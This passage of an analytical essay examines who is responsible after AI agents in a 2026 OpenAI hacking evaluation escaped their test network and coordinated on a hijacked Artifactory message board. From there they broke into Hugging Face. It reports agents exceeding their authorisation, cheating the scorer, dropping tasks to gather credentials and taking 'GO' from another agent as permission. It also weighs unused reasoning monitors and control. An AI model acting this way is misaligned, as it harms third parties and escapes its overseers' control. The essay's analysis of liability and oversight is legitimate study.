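| The creators of ExploitGym | That many targets may be unbreakable by the intended route | The tasks and the published description of the scoring |
| JFrog, which makes Artifactory | That customers depend on the program and that any such program may have flaws | The code, though not how OpenAI connected it |
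| The team that noticed the message board in May | That agents were communicating and had reached the internet | Whom to warn, and how urgently |
| Staff on call on 27 June | That agents had taken over Artifactory and were using it as a board and a route | Their advice on stopping the run |
| Leaders who dealt with the failure in July | That Artifactory had failed; by OpenAI's account, not that the board existed | The response and, presumably, the restart |
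| Hugging Face | Nothing about the test | Its own servers and their weaknesses |

No one listed in the table knew everything. The trainers lacked the network alerts, and the staff on call might not have heard what happened in May. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which depends on what a person thought possible, could be low for every individual.

This is a problem of many hands. By the end of June, people at OpenAI had between them seen agents reach the internet, organise on a message board and seize control of a server. Anyone who had put these facts together would have expected another escape from the next hacking test. Each person's ignorance came from how information moved within the company, which the company could have changed. Matthias's argument applies only to behaviour that careful people could not have predicted, and they could have predicted another escape.

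Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI foresaw that hundreds of agents would drop their own tasks to join the attack, or that the target would be Hugging Face. But responsibility doesn't normally require such specific foresight, so its absence need not leave a gap in responsibility. A warehouse owner who stores petrol next to a heater is responsible for the fire even if he didn't predict the spark. The harm is unforeseeable only if it is described very precisely, and by that standard nobody would be responsible for most industrial accidents either.

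The contributors in the table are also not equally responsible. The creators of ExploitGym published difficult tasks for researchers and had no control over which network other people ran them on. JFrog's share depends on whether it knew about the flaws and how quickly it fixed them. Hugging Face's weaknesses helped the agents get in, but weak security doesn't make the victim of a break-in a culprit. Most of the remaining contributions were OpenAI's, so it is reasonable to hold the company responsible even while the shares of its staff are unclear. Thompson's warning still applies, because if the inquiry stops at the company, the people who decided to resume testing never have to explain why.

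The staff on call are the most likely to take more than their share of the blame. They had an alert and advised against stopping the run, so blaming them is a simple explanation. But the attack came from later runs, not the one they let continue.

A better candidate for a real gap in responsibility is the first sign of trouble, on 8 May, when an agent with a spreadsheet task tried to break out to the internet. Suppose it had succeeded and damaged somebody's server. If OpenAI had isolated its agents with ordinary care and had no earlier warning, it would be hard to name a person who deserved blame. Each incident weakens that excuse for the next company that runs similar tests, because that company has been warned. According to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, OpenAI's own August report called the attack a "warning shot".

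### What agency law expects of an agent

Lawyers have long dealt with people who act for others and go too far. In agency law, an agent agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares this with how computer scientists think about AI agents, mainly in online shopping.

Both fields start from the fact that instructions are never complete. Agency law fills the gaps with implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal asks an agent to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. The agent may choose a $95 courier over the $75 post if the post has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

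The Medicare agent exceeded its authority under this test, regardless of what its prompt left out, because a human researcher asked for a spending figure could not reasonably have taken that as permission to run commands on a government server.

The comparison fails when the human agent has to pay the $50, because a software agent has no money and no fear of a lawsuit. Its share of the liability must fall on someone else, either a person who deployed or built it or the victim. The law has its own gap here, even when everyone agrees about who did what.

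Riedl and Desai add two duties that discussions of alignment often leave out, loyalty and disclosure. An agent betrays its user if it finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because its maker has a deal with the more expensive seller, and the user may never find out. Disclosure lets outsiders know whose agent they are dealing with. Shambaugh never learned who ran MJ Rathbun, and Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing whose agents had done it. A reliable way to trace an agent to its operator would have helped both, and it would make many cases of the problem of many hands easier to solve.

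They were more optimistic about safety than later events justify. They thought that because alignment training makes models better at inferring what users leave unsaid, an agent with a harmless objective was increasingly unlikely to find and carry out a plan that overtly harms others. In 2026, an agent looking for a figure on skin medicines did something close to that.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt draws on agency law and on the economics of principals and agents, which studies what happens when one party delegates work to a better-informed one. A principal can normally offer incentives, monitor the agent, and punish disloyalty. Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret and that act at great speed and scale.

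The incidents partly support his view of monitoring. No supervisor could have read 70,000 messages and files as agents posted them, but the automated monitoring that OpenAI added afterwards might have caught the attack. Incentives are less straightforward. Developers can influence a model with rewards far more directly than an employer can influence a clerk with a bonus, but OpenAI's rewards helped teach its agents to cheat.

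Kolt also discusses agents delegating to other agents, which lengthens the chain between a person's request and the final act. On the Hugging Face message board, some agents worked on assignments from other agents, and no human had approved the division of labour. In agency law, whether an agent may appoint a subagent depends on what the principal has authorised. A developer could build such a limit into its software by letting agents pass on work only through a channel that keeps a record.

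Kolt's remedies are inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means designing agents to respect the interests of people besides the principal, which is what Services Australia needed. Visibility means others can find out where agents are operating and on whose behalf. Liability has to hold somebody responsible when the other two fail, and his argument gives a reason to place it on people who can still change the system, since a penalty cannot deter the agent.

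### Negligence without a verdict on the model

Negligence law already places liability on people in this way. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, described existing law as a starting point at a discussion in Washington. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Rieke said. A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

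None of the four elements concerns the model's goals. In 2024 Air Canada defended a claim over its chatbot, which had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity (Collard, 2026, *AI acts like an employee*). The Canadian tribunal ruled that the airline owed the passenger a duty of care and was responsible for the false information. It did not need to decide whether the chatbot had misunderstood the policy or ignored it.

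A negligence claim over the Hugging Face attack could proceed in the same way. The claimant would compare the restart on 7 July with what a reasonable company does after its agents have reached the internet and taken over a server. It would hardly matter whether the agents were after answers or the scorer. Their reasoning would still be useful evidence, because it shows what OpenAI could have detected by reading it.

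Negligence law also works fairly well when several people inside a company contribute to a harm. An employer is generally liable for the carelessness of its employees at work, so a claimant doesn't always have to prove which of them was careless. It is harder to combine what different employees knew. In a 1987 case about a bank's failure to report large cash transactions, a US appeals court accepted that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been reluctant to use this idea to prove intent, because combining what several innocent people knew does not establish an intent to do wrong.

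Much about the four elements is open to dispute. There is no settled standard for isolating agents in a test, and the American agencies published their practices three months after the attack. Courts often restrict claims for purely financial loss. The panellists in Washington expected particular difficulty if several parties had modified an open-source model, or if a user had deliberately directed the agent to do wrong. In the second situation, the company can argue that the user's crime broke the causal link between its carelessness and the harm, and the court must then decide whether the company should have foreseen such a user.

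Criminal law starts with the person's state of mind. The main US statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires a person to access a computer *intentionally* without authorisation. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. GTG-1002's members easily meet this requirement because they wanted access to the networks they targeted, and using Claude to get it is no defence.

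No one has shown that OpenAI's staff wanted access to Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. Under US law, a company can commit a crime through an employee who has the necessary intent, but no employee seems to have had it here. The agents wrote that they were exceeding their authorisation. The same statement in an employee's email would be strong evidence against the company, but an agent is not a legal person, so its intent does not count as the company's.

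Some of this gap is deliberate. Criminal law punishes only people with a guilty mind, and the Washington panel warned against assuming that a developer has one because its agent did something unlawful. Australia's review suggested an offence based on failing to take reasonable steps, which would bring criminal law closer to negligence. The drawback is that it would punish companies for carelessness that civil courts could already make them pay for.

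Victims may also need a way to recover their losses when no court finds fault. The panel discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance and liability for nuclear accidents in the United States. Insurers would struggle to price it because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share weaknesses.

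## How companies, critics and officials choose between the explanations

A court can take years to decide who was responsible for an incident, but companies, critics and officials start explaining it within days. The political scientist Deborah Stone studied such explanations in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989). Her causal stories are frames, accounts of an event that select one cause and so imply whom to blame and what to fix. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, summarises her four types:

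- **Intentional cause.** Somebody knowingly did harm. Cigarette makers who went on selling tobacco after receiving evidence that it was harmful are an example.
- **Inadvertent cause.** People acted deliberately but did not intend the result. An American law of 2001 that was meant to raise every pupil's reading and maths led to cuts in programmes for gifted children.
- **Accidental cause.** Nobody is at fault, as with a hurricane.
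- **Mechanical cause.** The harm came through something without a will of its own that people had "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain consequences.

People can often choose between these explanations without saying anything false. In 2018, Hawaii sent out a false warning of an incoming missile. A person caused the false alarm, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system, which directed attention to the software.

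Stone's article is about the consequences of such choices. According to *Science, Politics, & Environmental Policy*, a set of university course notes on the article, people can always choose which cause to address, and each choice places the responsibility and the burden of reform differently. The notes also describe science as a limit on which stories people can successfully tell, and include a question for students about how that limit works. The Hugging Face break-in offers a way to check this, because many people had committed to an explanation before the detailed evidence came out on 26 August 2026.

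### Three accounts and their remedies

At least three accounts of the break-in rely on true facts.

| Account | Stone's type | Supporting facts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model | Mechanical or intentional | Agents wrote that they were out of bounds and carried on | Change the training; slow development if that fails |
| A negligent company | Inadvertent | OpenAI staff saw warning signs from May onwards | Isolation, monitoring, liability |
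| An unlucky configuration | Accidental | Unknown software flaws coincided with impossible tasks | Patch the flaws, repair the tasks, resume testing |

The misaligned model fits Stone's types badly. It resembles a mechanical cause in that people trained it, but they did not train it to do what it did. Anyone who says that the agents *wanted* to break in is telling an intentional story with software as the culprit, a case Stone had no reason to cover in 1989.

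This account also has the most demanding remedy. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a blog post from the day after OpenAI's disclosure, argues that developers have to fix the training because better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough. It adds, "We do not know how to do that." If that is right, the remaining option is to delay more capable models until somebody knows how.

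The negligence account supports measures that already exist. Axios gave this account in August, when it reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that fits this account. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had covered the 27 June alert, the staff on call would have had to pause the run, because the alert was real.

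Bad luck has the cheapest remedy, but OpenAI had in effect already tried it in early July, shortly before the agents escaped again.

### The missing attacker

For five days in July, it was reasonable to guess that an outsider had deliberately attacked Hugging Face. The company had announced that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but that it did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, beginning with a malicious dataset. It had contacted the FBI, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. Investigators also had a recent precedent for a human culprit, because the GTG-1002 hackers had used an AI agent to break into companies less than a year earlier.

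OpenAI ended that speculation on 21 July by naming its own models. It is hard to see how an attacker could have been involved, because OpenAI was the only user and its instructions limited each agent to an assigned target. Someone could in theory have hidden an instruction in the model's training, but no published evidence suggests this.

The closest thing to an order came from another agent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had asked it to attack its test target, "not external HF." Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

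Blaming an attacker would have suited OpenAI best, since it would have made the company a bystander or even a fellow victim. But the evidence ruled out that explanation, and OpenAI rejected it a day after linking its agents to the break-in. A sceptic could argue that silence would have been dangerous anyway, because Hugging Face had detailed logs and the FBI was involved.

### Who gave which account

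Each of the other accounts could serve an interest of the people who gave it. That does not show that they gave it because of that interest, or that the account is wrong.

In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) presented the break-in mainly as a security incident. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the test environment as "highly isolated". The company wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. It did not call them misaligned, although it promised stronger alignment along with better containment and monitoring. This account emphasizes how capable the models are, and in the same statement OpenAI encouraged security teams to apply for access to them.

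In a quotation for that statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that AI safety would not be solved "by any single company working in secret", and called for broad access to AI for every defender. His company hosts openly shared models, so it benefits if people accept that conclusion. He did not criticise OpenAI in the quotation. The two companies were investigating together, OpenAI was giving Hugging Face special access to its models, and Hugging Face's own weaknesses had helped the agents get in.

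Ajeya Cotra was one of the three outside researchers who investigated the attack. In a personal essay the week of the August reports, she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also thought it likely that within six months agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. People who study loss of control gain influence and funding when others share their alarm. But Cotra had read the agents' transcripts, which most commentators had not, and she listed five things she had been wrong about before she read the transcripts.

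Security practitioners mostly blamed the engineering. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel, a field chief technology officer at the security company Tenable, calls for strict legal liability and hard technical limits on agents. He expects insurers to refuse to cover companies whose agents lack such limits. Firms like Tenable would benefit from these measures because they sell security products. Montel holds the developer responsible for the model and the business that deploys it responsible for what the agent can access. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the Hugging Face incident, so the division makes no difference there.

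Officials tend to look for a company that failed in a duty, partly because they can subpoena, fine or regulate a company but not a model. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI and Australia's plans for new laws after the Medicare break-in both fit this pattern. An elected government gains from being seen to hold a foreign company to account, especially when its own website had a serious flaw. Albanese nevertheless invited criticism of his own government by promising to examine its failure to notice the intrusion. The American agencies' term "control incident" avoids most of this argument.

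### The dispute over "rogue"

The word "rogue" quickly appeared in headlines. A day after the disclosure, Nolan (2026) reported the incident as a "wake-up call" in Fortune's *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* attributed the claim in its title to OpenAI's blog post.

Neither that post nor the one from August contains the word "rogue". Montel objects that the word presents a software failure as an unpredictable act of rebellion and gives companies a scapegoat. TechRadar states in its introduction to his interview that companies themselves have used the label in many cases. For OpenAI's two main posts on Hugging Face, at least, his objection applies to the headline writers.

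Specialists also disagree about the word, largely because they mean different things by it. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He agreed, though, that the agent had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant a model with malicious goals of its own.

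They do disagree about whether the agent did as it was told. Hobbhahn said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task, and the August reports supported him. The agent that waited for "GO" doesn't fit either account well. It waited for permission but accepted it from another agent that had no authority to give it.

Montel says an agent nearly always does "precisely what it was optimized to do", by a route that its developers failed to anticipate. OpenAI's training records partly support this, since the company had rewarded cheating. But rewarding some shortcuts in training is different from asking for a break-in. If "optimized to do" covers whatever a model does after training, it fits any possible behaviour and so doesn't explain why a model behaved as it did.

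Calling an agent rogue doesn't necessarily excuse its maker. Banks use the same word for traders who hide their losses. In 2008 French regulators fined Société Générale €4 million for weak controls after Jérôme Kerviel's concealed trades cost it nearly €5 billion. Hobbhahn also used the word while making a demand of the developer: "You have to be able to contain it."

Experiments can test whether the word changes how the public assigns blame. The Alex-3 experiment with managers gave mixed results. Epstein, Levine, Rand and Rahwan varied the description more directly in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). They told participants about a work of art made with an AI program, which they described to some as a tool and to others as an agent. Participants given the agent description assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the people who had developed the technology.

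If that result also holds for harm, calling a system autonomous would shift blame from its user to its maker, the opposite of what Montel fears. But an art sale is very different from a break-in, and OpenAI was both user and maker. Neither experiment tested a company's statement after an incident, so Montel's claim about "rogue" remains plausible but unproven.

### Do companies pick the account that suits them?

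Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at the Refugee Law Lab at York University, accuses companies of "responsibility laundering". She told The Indian Express that companies change how they describe AI depending on the harm. She said they present themselves as worried guardians of an autonomous, hard-to-control system when the harm is spectacular and public, but call the system a mere tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane and easy to attribute.

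OpenAI pointed to the user over Adam Raine's death, xAI pointed to its users over the Grok images, and Amazon blamed "user error" for its outage. After the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI spoke of a "warning shot" for the world and wrote that the risks would need the whole industry's attention.

Other cases do not fit. Anthropic's test break-ins were spectacular and public, but in July the company attributed them mainly to its own test set-up, not to an uncontrollable model. Replit's deletion was mundane, but Replit's chief executive did not blame the customer. Some of the variation also reflects the facts of each case. People had asked Grok for the pictures, whereas OpenAI had no outside user to blame for the Hugging Face incident.

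A fairer test would compare what one company told different audiences about the same event. OpenAI's two publications of 26 August come close to allowing this. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post that they "should" have. It admitted a failure only in the blog post, since "could" means only that a better outcome was possible. The weaker word is in the longer, more formal document, as a cautious lawyer would prefer, but the difference may also be an accident of editing.

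Molnar also objects to who gets to define the danger. She argues that if only the builders of a technology can understand it, only they can credibly describe its risks. She also says that talk of catastrophe moves regulation "into the future tense". Calling the break-in a "warning shot" has some of that effect, because it presents the break-in mainly as a sign of worse to come, even though Hugging Face had already been hacked. However, OpenAI used the phrase in a post that also listed immediate changes to its own security.

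### Statements against interest

An account deserves more trust when it goes against the speaker's interests. OpenAI seems to have gone against its own when it called its models misaligned, since it sells models and one of those involved in the break-in was already on the market. According to CyberScoop's summary, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

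On a sceptical reading, "misaligned" is a fairly comfortable thing for a developer to admit. Every developer has the problem, so admitting it doesn't single anyone out as careless, and it draws attention to how much the models can do. The blame also fell mostly on a research prototype that OpenAI had already withdrawn, while the hundredfold drop under the production set-up made its products look safe.

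OpenAI's admissions about its monitoring are harder to explain away. It was already using automated monitors to read the reasoning of agents in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. Someone suing for negligence would want to show that the company had a precaution like this and left it unused. OpenAI also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It probably had to publish something about monitoring because outside researchers had seen the transcripts, but it did not have to explain how well the unused monitors would have worked.

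It is less obvious which admission would damage Anthropic more. When it blamed its test set-up in July, it accepted responsibility for the repairs, and it later wrote new rules for its testing partners. A sceptic would answer that blaming the set-up protected the product, because customers buy the model, not the test environment. Anthropic gave up that protection in September, when it reversed its account and described biased reasoning and recklessness in its models. Even then, it could point to newer models that had done better in its comparison, and a member of Congress had already questioned the July account.

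OpenAI and Anthropic therefore started from different explanations, each with some commercial advantage, and both moved towards misalignment after studying more transcripts. Self-interest alone would not obviously push both the same way. However, by September the heads of both companies were calling for slower development, and this may explain the shift because evidence of misaligned models supports their call. The Indian Express reports scepticism about why they had converged on that position. The campaign explains OpenAI's shift less well than Anthropic's, because OpenAI had already changed its description in August.

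Critics can also concede points against their own position. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose risks depend largely on the institutions that use it. After the incidents, the two acknowledged that companies had applied basic controls less well than the pair had expected, and that agents had become better at exploiting weak environments. They kept their main conclusion, so a sceptic could say they had conceded little. They now want both better alignment and stronger outside controls, with companies liable for harm their agents do even in internal tests.

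### What the August reports changed

The reports of 26 August allow a comparison between what people claimed early and what the evidence later supported.

| Explanation given before 26 August | What the August reports added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agents did what OpenAI asked | Their instructions limited them to one vulnerability, and some wrote that they had gone further | Ruled out |
| They wanted stolen test answers | They could already calculate the answers, and many wanted to fool the scorer | Incomplete |
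| They found an unexpected way out of an isolated environment | OpenAI staff had noticed forbidden internet access in May | True of the flaw, misleading about the event |
| OpenAI monitored the test poorly | Its existing monitors were not running on these tests | Strengthened |
| The model was misaligned | Training had rewarded similar cheating | Strengthened |

The explanation that blamed an unlucky configuration was respectable before the reports, but lost the most credibility after them. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions experts who suspected a botched test environment, but dismisses attempts to describe the event as anything other than "a misaligned AI going rogue". Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world entirely, though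 he admitted he did not know the details. By the end of August, anyone blaming bad luck had to explain why it had lasted since May. OpenAI still called the incident an outlier, but no longer offered that as the whole explanation.

The evidence strengthened the case for both negligence and misalignment, which are compatible explanations. A company or critic could still emphasise the model or the management, but leaving either out would now mean omitting published facts.

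The reports did much less to settle how alarming the incident was. Cotra saw it as a large step towards AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor did not think it showed people losing control, because the agents were still trying to complete assigned tasks, humans could intervene, and there was little evidence that the agents had persistent goals of their own. Their first reason is the weakest, since some agents had dropped their own tasks to gather access and credentials for the group. The second is stronger, since OpenAI could stop the runs once it noticed. Cotra's percentage has no agreed scale, so more detail about July could not confirm or refute it.

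Further evidence could help people choose between the remaining explanations, but the developer usually holds it. On the day of the reports, Forlini referred in her headline to what OpenAI had still not disclosed. In July METR had asked that independent investigators be allowed to run the models involved, interview staff, search the training data, and repeat training without parts of that data to see what had caused the behaviour. OpenAI announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has just broken into another company, but it also prevents anyone from rerunning the attack to see what would have stopped it.
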